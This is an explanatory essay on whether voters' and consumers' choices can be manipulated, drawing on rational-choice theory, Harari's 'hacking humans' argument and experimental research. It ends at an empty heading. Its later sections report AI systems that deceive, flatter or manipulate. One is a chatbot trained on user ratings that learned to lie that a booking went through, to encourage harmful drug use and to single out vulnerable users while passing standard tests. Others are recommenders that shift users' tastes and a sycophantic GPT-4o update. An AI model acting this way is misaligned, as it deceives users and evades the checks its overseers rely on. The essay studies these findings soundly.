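# Can Human Choices Be Hacked? Manipulation and the Rational-Actor View of Markets and Democracy

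## What models of rational voters and consumers assume

Elections turn many individual choices into a government, and markets turn them into a set of prices and products. Both results get much of their authority from the idea that they add up what people themselves want. Towfigh, in *Rational Choice and Its Limits*, finds this idea throughout modern democratic thought, in which parties compete, competition aggregates citizens' interests, and voters shop for policies much as consumers shop for goods.

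That authority is in doubt if someone else can produce the choices. This worry is old, because voters and buyers have always depended on interested parties for information. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) point out in *Persuasion* that sellers supply much of the information about products, candidates supply much of the information about candidates, and firms supply the financial data that investors use to judge them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has put forward a recent and strong version of the worry, claiming that human beings can be "hacked", meaning that someone who knows how a person decides can use that knowledge to produce a belief, desire or action of their choosing in that person.

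How much damage such influence would do depends on what defenders of markets or elections assume about people. They usually assume that people are rational, self-interested actors. That description combines four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

### The four assumptions

Economists' core definition of rationality is narrower than the everyday one. *Rationality in Economics* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2018) defines a person as rational if their preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can rank any two options, if only as equally good. Transitivity means that someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, also likes tea at least as much as juice. If the preferences also meet a technical condition called continuity, a utility function can represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred options.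 When outcomes are uncertain, further axioms imply that the person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. None of these conditions requires the preferences to be wise, so a chain-smoker whose preferences are complete and transitive counts as rational.

The probabilities in that sum are beliefs, and the second assumption concerns how beliefs respond to evidence. A rational actor revises them by Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E has come in:

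P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that the mayor has mismanaged the city's money, and an independent auditor then publishes a critical report. Auditors write such reports in 80% of cases of mismanagement and in 20% of cases where the books are sound. The voter's new belief should be 0.8 × 0.4 divided by (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. If the report had come from a rival's campaign, which would have attacked the mayor whatever the books showed, it would carry no information and the voter should stay at 40%. So a rival who passes off an attack as an audit can move this voter by 33 percentage points, even though the voter calculates correctly.

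The third assumption is that preferences are given, meaning that people's wants exist before, and independently of, the seller or campaign trying to satisfy them. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) defend a bold version of this assumption, that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everybody. They were arguing against the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that the central function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker replied that people want goods for what they can produce with them. A buyer of jewellery may be after prestige. If x is the amount of jewellery, A the amount of advertising and Z the prestige, then Z = g(A) × x, where g is the prestige the buyer expects from each unit of jewellery. The effective price of prestige is the price of jewellery divided by g. An advertisement that doubles g halves the effective price,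 so the buyer may well buy more jewellery even though their taste for prestige hasn't changed.

The reply is ingenious, but it offers limited reassurance. Stigler and Becker allow that buyers may be wrong about what a product delivers, so a misleading advertisement can still influence buyers with fixed tastes by changing their beliefs about the product.

The fourth assumption is self-interest, which people often confuse with rationality. *Rational != Self-interested* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, distinguishes the two: "Self-interest is the end, rationality is the means." Dhami and al-Nowaihi make the same point formally. The definition of rational preferences allows a person to rank outcomes by what other people get, and self-regard is an extra assumption that economists have usually added.

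Manipulation, on a working definition, is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning. It can violate any of the first three assumptions. A manipulator may exploit an inconsistency in someone's preferences, get them to misread evidence, or give them a desire they did not have. Whether people act in their own self-interest is a poor test of manipulation. A childless homeowner who votes for higher taxes to fund schools goes against narrow self-interest but may not have been manipulated, and swindlers often rely on their victims' self-interest. Studies showing that people vote against their financial interests are therefore weak evidence, by themselves, that those people were manipulated.

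A fully rational person can still be steered. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows that a prosecutor who chooses how to structure the evidence can raise the average chance of conviction even when the judge is rational.

### What the buyer's choice is supposed to show

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers' choices decide what firms produce and are the right measure of what serves buyers. The economist W. H. Hutt coined the term in 1936. According to Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, Hutt meant it as an ideal for judging economic systems and based it on an analogy between buying and voting. Hutt was mainly concerned with power. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumer welfare or market efficiency and instead asked why consumers in a free society should have so much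 control over production.

Later economists relied more on the link between consumers' choices and their welfare. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, describes how economists treat the preference ordering that explains what a person buys as the measure of that person's welfare. Hammond calls this a value judgement and observes that most governments reject it in some cases, as when they suppress the narcotics trade or make children go to school. Manipulation would weaken both versions of the idea, because sellers who shape demand hold some of the power that Hutt wanted consumers to have, and purchases become a worse guide to what is good for the purchaser.

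The first welfare theorem, the best-known formal result in favour of markets, relies on the same step. According to the theorem, when complete, competitive markets reach equilibrium, no rearrangement of goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) lists stable preferences among the conditions, along with equal access to information, no side effects on third parties and no one-sided bargaining power, and adds that the strict conditions never hold in practice. Even when they do hold, the theorem does not establish that the outcome is fair. In Hammond's example, an economy can be Pareto efficient even though a dictator consumes everything beyond what keeps a population of slaves alive.

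In the theorem, "better off" means "higher in the person's own ranking", and the proof takes that ranking as an input, wherever it came from. If an advertiser had determined part of the ranking beforehand, the market could still serve it with perfect efficiency, but we would lose the reason for caring about that kind of efficiency.

### Downs's voter

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs applied the same model to voters. His voter estimates the benefits, from policed streets to clean water, that each party would bring if it governed for the next term, then subtracts the opposition's total from the incumbents'. The voter chooses the incumbents if the difference is positive, chooses the opposition if it is negative, and stays home if it is zero. Because promises are unreliable, the voter relies mostly on comparing what the government delivered in the term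 just ending with a guess at what the opposition would have done. Downs counts the satisfaction of helping others among the benefits, so this voter need not be selfish in the ordinary sense.

In a companion article, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) places voters and parties on a line from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Each voter has a favourite point and likes a party less the further it is from that point, so in the simplest case the voter picks the nearest party. Parties that start at 25 and 75 both move towards 50 if most voters are near the middle, but move apart if voters cluster at the two ends. As a simplification, Downs holds the spread of voters fixed, and a footnote explains that this avoids discussing the historical, sociological and psychological forces that change it. Another footnote concedes that the alternatives on offer influence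 the preferences of rising generations.

Downs's most famous conclusion, known as rational ignorance, is that it makes sense for most such voters to stay uninformed, apart from what they pick up without effort from friends, newspapers and the radio. Suppose that having the better party in office is worth $1,000 to someone, and that a single vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. For the purpose of voting, finding out which party is better is then worth about a tenth of a cent, too little to justify almost any effort. Everybody might gain from an informed electorate, but each person gets that benefit whether or not they are informed themselves. In a passage from the book that DBx (2017) reproduces on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, Downs concludes that "the election does not reflect the true consent of the governed."

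Ignorance also makes voters open to persuasion. Downs argues that no persuasion could change the vote of a rational citizen with perfect knowledge. But when voters are unsure which party serves them, people with a cause can win votes without lying, by supplying only the facts that help it. This costs money, so those who have money get more than an equal share of influence, even though everyone has one vote. Parties are somewhat constrained, because voters save effort by comparing their general ideologies, and a party that drops its ideology or acts against it loses voters' trust. Still, in the standard model of the rational voter, voters could be steered a good deal decades before anyone could target messages by computer.

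### Predicting behaviour and justifying institutions

Economists often answer the complaint that nobody thinks like this with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts, not by how realistic its assumptions are. *Rabin (2002) on Psychology and Economics* (2015), an outline of an article by the economist Matthew Rabin, presents his opposing view that more realistic assumptions make for better economics, because people's departures from the model are common and systematic. Systematic mistakes lean in the same direction, so they do not cancel out across a large market or electorate as random mistakes tend to.

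Friedman's answer, even if it is right, covers only the descriptive use of the model. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia entry, separates a descriptive form of consumer sovereignty from a normative one, and the same distinction applies throughout the subject. A supermarket predicting how a price cut will affect sales need only assume that buyers behave roughly as if they had stable preferences. Someone who argues that the extra sales left the buyers better off must also assume that the preferences were really the buyers' own and that their beliefs about the product were not badly wrong. Stigler and Becker make clear that they have the descriptive use in mind, since they propose to choose between theories of taste by seeing which is more productive for analysis. Even complete success on that test would not show that advertising leaves people's desires unchanged.

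The best-known departures from the model are framing and default effects. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result, but most preferred the gamble when the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die for certain. A person with one consistent ranking of outcomes would not switch. Default effects occur because people tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. For example, many more employees end up in a pension plan when the employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. This is a less clear-cut failure of rationality, since filling in forms takes effort and an employee may reasonably take the default as advice. In *Psychology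 and Economics*, Rabin (1998) uses a wider body of such findings to question the standard model's assumptions that preferences are stable and beliefs are rationally formed. These findings show that whoever writes the question or sets the default has some power over the answer, but not how much power anyone has over a vote or a purchase that people care about.

### How experiments measure influence

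The best evidence on that comes largely from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, expose one group to a message, and attribute the average difference between the groups to the message. In a survey experiment, participants read something or have a conversation, and researchers then ask for their views, often within minutes. Nearly everyone assigned to the message receives it, in conditions that make it easy to pay attention. In a field experiment, researchers try to reach people during their ordinary activities, and many never open the letter or answer the door. The outcome is often something people did, such as voting or buying. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also draw on natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control, such as the spread of a television channel, expose some places to a message and not others.

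Researchers report many results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise in a candidate's support from 40% to 45% is 5 percentage points, or a 12.5% increase. In one field experiment in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, canvassers in New Haven went door to door before the 1998 congressional election. Turnout was 47.2% in the group assigned to visits and 44.8% in the comparison group, a difference of 2.4 points. The canvassers reached only about 28% of the people on their list, so the effect on the people they reached was much larger.

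To correct for this, DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a persuasion rate, the share of people whose behaviour a message changes among those who receive it and would not have acted that way already. In their example, mailings raise a group's turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of the group received one, and 80% would have voted anyway, the mailings could have changed the behaviour of only 2% of the group (20% of 10%), and they persuaded half of those people to vote. A campaign that does little to change an election may therefore still seem alarming because of how easily it moved the people it reached. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn against treating the rate as a constant of human nature, since it varies with the message, the sender and what the audience already believed.

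For opinions rated on a scale, researchers use another measure, the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's answers normally vary. They divide the change in opinion by it so that they can compare studies with different scales. If ratings of a politician from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, a message that raises the average by 5 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. Changes in points do not convert to standard deviations at a fixed rate. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a 5-point change is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

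## The argument that human choice can be hacked

Harari set out the argument in two essays in the autumn of 2018, one in The Guardian and the other, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), in The Atlantic. Put together, and with later restatements filling some gaps, it runs as follows:

1. Liberal democracy and free markets treat the individual's feelings and choices as the final authority. The voter knows best, and the customer is always right.
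2. Those feelings and choices have causes that the individual did not choose, such as genes, biochemistry, family and national culture.
3. This did liberalism little practical harm in the past, because no outsider had the knowledge or the computing power to understand a person's mind better than its owner did.
4. Advances in biology, computing and data collection will soon give some governments and companies that understanding.
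5. Whoever has it can predict people's choices and also manipulate them, in large numbers and at low cost.
6. Votes and purchases then reflect what the manipulator wants, and they lose their authority.

For Step 4 to hold, a hacker need only know people slightly better than they know themselves. Harari makes this point in Guardian passages that the biologist Jerry Coyne reproduces in *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Harari grants that nobody can know a person perfectly, but he thinks most people know themselves rather badly. The Inquisition and the KGB lacked the means to know people even that well. At Davos two years later, Harari summarized the claim as a mock equation, B × C × D = AHH, meaning that biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to hack humans (*Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos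 in full*, 2020).

The Guardian essay also gives an example, which The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths* quotes. One person clicks on a false headline about a crime by immigrants, while a neighbour clicks on a false headline about Donald Trump preparing a nuclear strike. Each feels that the click was a free choice, but Harari says both "have been hacked." The example doesn't fully support that claim. Someone found out what each of them feared and used it to get a click, but getting a click is much easier than changing a vote. The headlines also worked by deceiving people, which false reports could do long before anyone had data on individual readers.

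In the Atlantic essay, Harari writes that democratic politics will become an emotional puppet show if somebody learns to manipulate the human heart "reliably, cheaply, and at scale". He adds that voters had already experienced a foretaste of this in recent elections. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which had built profiles of voters from Facebook data, was in the news that year. The essay's best-known line, that elections and free markets "might cease to make sense", comes from a different argument, in which he imagines people willingly handing over decisions because they have learned that an algorithm chooses their degree, job or spouse better than they do. The two arguments need different evidence, because the handover requires no deception and would be sped up by good advice, which would hardly count as manipulation.

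### How the argument has changed

Harari has since revised his account of who does the hacking and how. In 2018 he expected AI to "probably always obey its human masters" and feared that a small elite would use it on everyone else. Much of the data would come from biometric sensors that read blood pressure and brain activity. *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay first published in The Economist in 2023, argues that AI can hack people through conversation. An AI that has mastered language can form what feel like close relationships with millions of people at once, and these relationships can sway how they vote or what they buy. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, another Davos talk, given in January 2026, Harari called AI an agent that makes its own decisions and can lie and manipulate.

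The revision helps the argument in one respect, because step 4 no longer depends on using brain science to read feelings from the body. A chatbot can learn which replies work without any theory of why they work.

Another late addition is less convincing. Harari predicts in the 2026 talk that most of the words in people's minds will soon originate in machines. According to InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he concluded in an Oxford lecture that if people identify with their thoughts and machines produce those thoughts, machines control people. But most of the words in anyone's mind already come from outside sources, such as parents, teachers, newspapers and songs. Control requires someone or something to choose the words for a particular result and usually achieve it.

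### The profit motive

The argument also has to explain why companies would want to manipulate people's choices. Harari suggests that firms such as Google and Facebook are only superficially in the advertising business and that their real aim is to accumulate data. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gives a fuller account in her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that technology companies collect far more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do next, and sell those predictions to advertisers and other businesses. In her account, competition pushes companies to make their predictions more accurate, and they move from watching behaviour to modifying it because the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it.

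One of Zuboff's examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players around real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses could draw players to their premises by paying for the game to place attractions there. The players mostly knew where they were walking and enjoyed going there, but few would have thought of their walk as something a business had paid for.

Zuboff's account explains why firms would want to modify behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they are good at it, because an advertiser will pay for a prediction whether or not the advertisement changes anything. Suppose a shoe company pays to reach 1,000 people who are likely to buy running shoes, and 100 of them buy a pair. If 95 would have bought the shoes anyway, the platform has predicted well but modified the behaviour of only five people. It could have earned the same revenue without modifying anyone's behaviour.

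### Whether liberalism needs free will

Coyne agrees with Harari that people have no free will, in the sense that they could never have chosen differently. But he rejects the inference that this is a problem for liberalism. He sees liberalism as a set of guidelines that trial and error has shown to produce good societies, with equal opportunities and as much freedom as possible. A nation of determinists could support it on those grounds.

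Coyne has the stronger argument on free will. None of the rational-actor assumptions mentions it. A person could satisfy all of them even if genes and upbringing had settled every choice in advance, and a machine could vote the way Downs's voter does. Step 2 of Harari's argument therefore adds little to his case. If every choice has outside causes, then so do both the choice that a good teacher inspires and the one that a swindler induces, and the premise gives no basis for distinguishing them.

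Coyne's reply does not refute the rest of the argument, though. Trial and error has tested liberal institutions only when, on Harari's account, nobody could steer people reliably. If someone acquired that ability, the institutions' record would be a less certain guide to their future performance. Coyne answers this separately, doubting that the ability is coming, even this century, and complaining that Harari never makes clear how the hacking is supposed to happen. That was a reasonable complaint about the 2018 essays.

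Harari also attacked belief in free will because he thought the people who hold it would be the easiest to manipulate, since they wouldn't be on their guard. Coyne finds this far-fetched. A reader commenting below the post quotes the psychologist John Bargh in Harari's support. Bargh cites Tim Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who found that people worry little about attempts to influence them because they think they are in near-complete control of their own judgements. They believe, for example, that negative campaign advertising does not affect them. This is some evidence of complacency, but it doesn't show that complacent people change their votes more than wary ones do.

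Harari does not want to abandon liberalism either. He told The Forward that he would "definitely go for a liberal democracy" over the kind of regime emerging in Hungary, Turkey and Russia, but he also said that liberalism in its present form could not cope with the new century's problems.

### From predicting choices to controlling them

Step 5 is the weakest step in Harari's version of the argument. In the 2020 speech, he moves from prediction to control in a single sentence, claiming that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves can predict, manipulate, and ultimately make their decisions. But the ability to predict something does not imply the ability to control it, just as astronomers can predict eclipses to the second without being able to change the moon's path.

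To predict a vote, a campaign needs to know how likely a person is to support its candidate. To change the vote, it needs to know a difference:

effect of a message = P(support, with the message) − P(support, without it)

The voters who are easiest to predict are often the hardest to sway, because the same settled habits explain both. A party loyalist might have a 97% chance of supporting a candidate whether or not they receive a message. The campaign can predict that vote almost perfectly but gains nothing from doing so. An undecided voter with a 50% chance of supporting the candidate is as unpredictable as a voter can be, yet a message might raise that chance to 53%.

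It follows that knowing people better than they know themselves is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling them. A shop that puts chocolate beside the till will still sell it to someone who knows they cannot resist it. An employer who enrols staff in a pension by default changes what many of them do while knowing almost nothing about any one of them. A manipulator has to learn how people's choices respond to things the manipulator can change. Data that only records what people did is a poor source for this, much worse than experiments, which some websites run all the time by showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors.

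### Steering people through a model of them

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a three-stage method to show in the laboratory that prediction can be turned into control under the right conditions.

First, the researchers collected records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from the moves and results so far. The network keeps a running summary of what has happened to the player and roughly imitates a human chooser.

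Next, they froze the imitation and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary controlled what the imitation experienced in the game and earned points whenever the imitation behaved as the researchers wanted. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and does more of whatever raises its score. The adversary practised on an imitation because it needed far more practice than human volunteers could have provided.

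Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new people. In the version that adapts to the individual, the imitation followed the real player's choices instead of making its own. It used those choices to update its summary, and the adversary used the summary to select what happened next.

In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square on a screen, then saw a smiling face if they earned a reward or a sad face if they did not. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not simply reward the target square more often. The researchers trained the imitation on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards.

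Simulations showed how the adversary steered players toward the target. It began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the player was choosing the target regularly, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player missed most of them. Meanwhile it rewarded the target only now and then, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the player switched, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

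These tactics depended on knowing the kind of chooser involved. Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary to steer Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it succeeded in steering choices to the target about 73% of the time. Against the model that imitated human players, its success rate fell to 58%. The adversary designed for humans succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning. To that extent, the experiment supports Harari's idea that a good model of how someone decides gives power over them.

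It gives less support to the idea that the players were irrational. They saw only the results of the square they picked, and in those results the target did better. A careful Bayesian who knew nothing about the quota of 25 might well have favoured it too. The adversary influenced the players mostly by controlling the evidence they saw, as the prosecutor does in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

The second game comes closer to exploiting a weakness. Players had to press the space bar whenever they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how each player was doing. Players made an average of 11.7 errors with its ordering and 9.5 with a random one. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more prone to mistakes, but did not bunch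 them together, which would have alerted players. The gain of about two errors is modest, but the adversary achieved it without misinforming anyone or using personal data, by exploiting a lapse of attention that most people share.

The third was a game of trust. A human investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor passed on, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The researchers trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at the start to win the investor's confidence, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random. The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. It left a smaller gap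 than random repayment did, so the same technique can also benefit the person it is used on.

All three games are very different from an election. The participants were online recruits who earned 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiling face or unit of money in the two games that paid rewards. They had no long-held attachment to the options, as voters may have to a party. The adversary also controlled everything players learned about the game, and they had no other source or friend to consult. In the first two games, it had dozens or hundreds of turns, each with an immediate result, whereas a campaign sees one vote every few years and never learns how a particular person voted. The games more closely resemble services that people use many times a day and that choose most of what their users see.

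### Recommenders that gain by changing tastes

Recommender systems, which pick the next video, post or product, are services of that sort. Their operators usually judge them by engagement, or how much people click, watch or otherwise respond. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* how this can give a program an incentive to change its users, even if nobody intended it to.

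In their model, the engagement that a user gets from an item at time t is

r(t) = u(t) · x(t)

where u(t) is a list of numbers for the user's tastes at that moment and x(t) is a matching list for the features of the item. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose someone's taste is 2 for cooking and 1 for politics, and a video scores 0.5 on cooking and 1 on politics. Engagement is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the person's tastes moved to 1 for cooking and 4 for politics, the same video would produce 4.5.

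The recommender can thus raise engagement by finding better items or by changing u. Whether changing u is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the program plans. For example, serving a user's present tastes might yield 5 units of engagement a day, or 50 over ten days. Showing less welcome material might yield only 3 a day for three days but shift the user's tastes so that the remaining seven days yield 8 each, for a total of 65. A myopic recommender, which optimises only for the next response, will keep to the first plan, while one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole period will learn the second.

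The total includes no penalty for the shift. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still seem to perform well, provided the person stayed engaged. The first welfare theorem also takes preferences as given, so it doesn't account for such changes either.

To test the idea, they simulated users whose tastes all started near one point and let different recommenders loose on them. They then scored the items users chose in three ways: by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Carroll and colleagues call this last set "natural" preferences. They also trained a recommender on a broader objective, which adds the second and third scores to the first:

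u(t) · x(t) + a × [u(0) · x(t)] + b × [n(t) · x(t)]

Here u(0) stands for the starting tastes, n(t) for the natural tastes, and a and b for the weights the designer gives them. In the experiment, all three terms had equal weight.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
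| Long-horizon, broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users' tastes into one small region of the possible range. By their original standards, what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender moved them less far in the same direction, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The broader objective largely solved the problem but got about 30% less engagement than the unrestricted long-horizon system, a loss that would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

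This establishes an incentive to change users' tastes, but not how strongly real systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing tastes would benefit the system, by making users with some tastes more predictable than users with others, and they say that not every real setting will have that property. Their simulated users also drift on their own towards whatever tastes they expect the system to satisfy. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The "natural" baseline is also debatable. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender, and is glad of it, has moved away from the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, and the broader objective would penalise the system for that.

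### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings has a similar incentive, since it can get a good rating by being useful or by manipulating the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, had it talk to simulated users, and trained it further on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated this cycle several times in four kinds of conversation.

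When users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, the chatbot learned to supply it. It also learned to agree with almost any political opinion, however extreme. In another setting, its ticket-booking tool failed and users gave it poor ratings if it admitted the error, so it learned to lie that the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.

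The researchers then made only some users in the drug-use conversations exploitable and had the rest reward sound advice. With 2% of users exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while answering everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this because they don't imitate the few users whom the chatbot treats differently.

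Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

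The results weaken Harari's 2018 assumption that a human elite would have to direct the manipulation. Nobody told this chatbot to target anyone, and the researchers found similar effects in other models, including one about three times the size. But the simulated users did what the researchers had set them up to do. Williams and colleagues also call the setting with undecided users unrealistic, and it is the only one in which the chatbot talked users into a harmful act they had not already decided on. In the drug-use and political conversations, it endorsed what users already wanted or believed. This can do serious damage, but it is different from giving someone a desire they did not have.

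Evidence from real people has come in since, mostly for the milder effects. Wen and colleagues, whose work from the same year Williams and colleagues cite in support, found that training on human ratings can make a model better at misleading the people who check its answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering and agreeable. According to the company's post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its pre-release tests missed the problem, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The episode confirms that the pull towards pleasing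 users exists in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The post describes the model's behaviour but includes no measurement of whether any user went on to believe, buy or vote differently.

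## The argument that competition rewards manipulation

Firms had reasons to shape their customers' wants and exploit their weaknesses long before chatbots existed. Since the 1950s, several economists and lawyers have argued that competitive markets ordinarily produce manipulation, even without new technology or unusually wicked people. If they are right, manipulation threatens consumer sovereignty whether or not anyone ever learns to hack people in Harari's sense.

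### Where wants come from

John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist whom Stigler and Becker set out to answer, attacked the assumption that preferences are given. Economists justified ever-rising output by the wants it satisfied. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith objected that this justification fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined a man who wakes each morning to demons that give him a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would make sense to find him the goods, however odd. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

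Galbraith argued that production creates the wants it satisfies. It does this passively when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, and actively when producers advertise. He called this the dependence effect. He concluded that economists cannot assume a society is better off when it produces more, since its wants may have grown along with its goods.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist and leading defender of free markets, accepted much of the premise but denied the conclusion. In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), he thought that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from others. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If wants had little value whenever production created them, literature would have little value too, which Hayek considered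 absurd.

Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not determine its worth. But Galbraith's chapter also contains a case that is harder for Hayek to answer, a town doctor who knocks over pedestrians with his car to keep the hospital full. The novelist and the doctor both create the demand that they or their colleagues serve. Readers, however, are usually glad to have acquired the taste, while the pedestrians would rather not have needed a hospital bed. A critic of an advertiser must therefore show both that the advertiser created a want and that the buyers would have been better off without it.

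Hayek also argued that although each producer tries to shape what people want, none can "determine" it, because success also depends on what rival producers do and on the example of other consumers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could, so part of their dispute is a question of fact. But rivalry protects buyers from a single producer better than from a whole industry. Competing soft-drink makers may cancel out one another's efforts to promote a brand while together persuading people to drink more soft drinks.

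### The phishing equilibrium

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, argue that competition can push sellers into manipulating people, whereas Hayek counted on it to limit what any one seller could do. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the idea to a conversation some 25 years earlier, in which Daniel Kahneman said that psychology starts from the idea of human beings as error-prone machines, while economics starts from equilibrium, a state in which no opportunity for profit remains. Together, the two ideas imply that some firm will exploit any mistake people make that offers unusual profits.

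Akerlof and Shiller's *Phishing for Phools* (2015) calls the result a phishing equilibrium. The book uses "phish" broadly to mean getting people to do something that serves the phisher's interest but not their own. A "phool" is anyone who falls for it. Some phools act on misleading information, as Enron's shareholders did when they relied on the company's accounts. Others misread the facts because of a cognitive bias, or let their emotions override their common sense.

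The slot machine is their example of how the same profit motive can serve people and harm them. In the 1880s and 1890s, slot machines were vending machines that sold chewing gum or chocolate. Gambling versions appeared around 1893, and by 1899 a newspaper described saloon crowds who played them from morning to night. More than a century later, the anthropologist Natasha Schüll met a hotel worker in Las Vegas called Mollie, who played until her money was gone. Better information about the odds would not have helped Mollie, because she did not expect to win.

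Akerlof and Shiller call themselves admirers of free markets and think most business people are only trying to make a good living. But a manager who declines to exploit customers' weaknesses tends to lose out to one with fewer qualms. Social norms and regulation slow this process but do not remove the competitive pressure behind it.

Akerlof's account of the 2008 financial crisis applies the argument to credit-rating agencies, the firms that grade the safety of bonds. Companies seeking ratings once wanted accurate ones and did not go elsewhere after a low grade. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business, while investors kept trusting the grades. The agencies then systematically overrated securities backed by mortgages. In this account, more competition gave buyers worse information. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, disputes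 this history. He points out that regulators had given the agencies their central role, and that many banks kept the securities they had created, which suggests the banks had deceived themselves too.

### Elections as a market for manipulation

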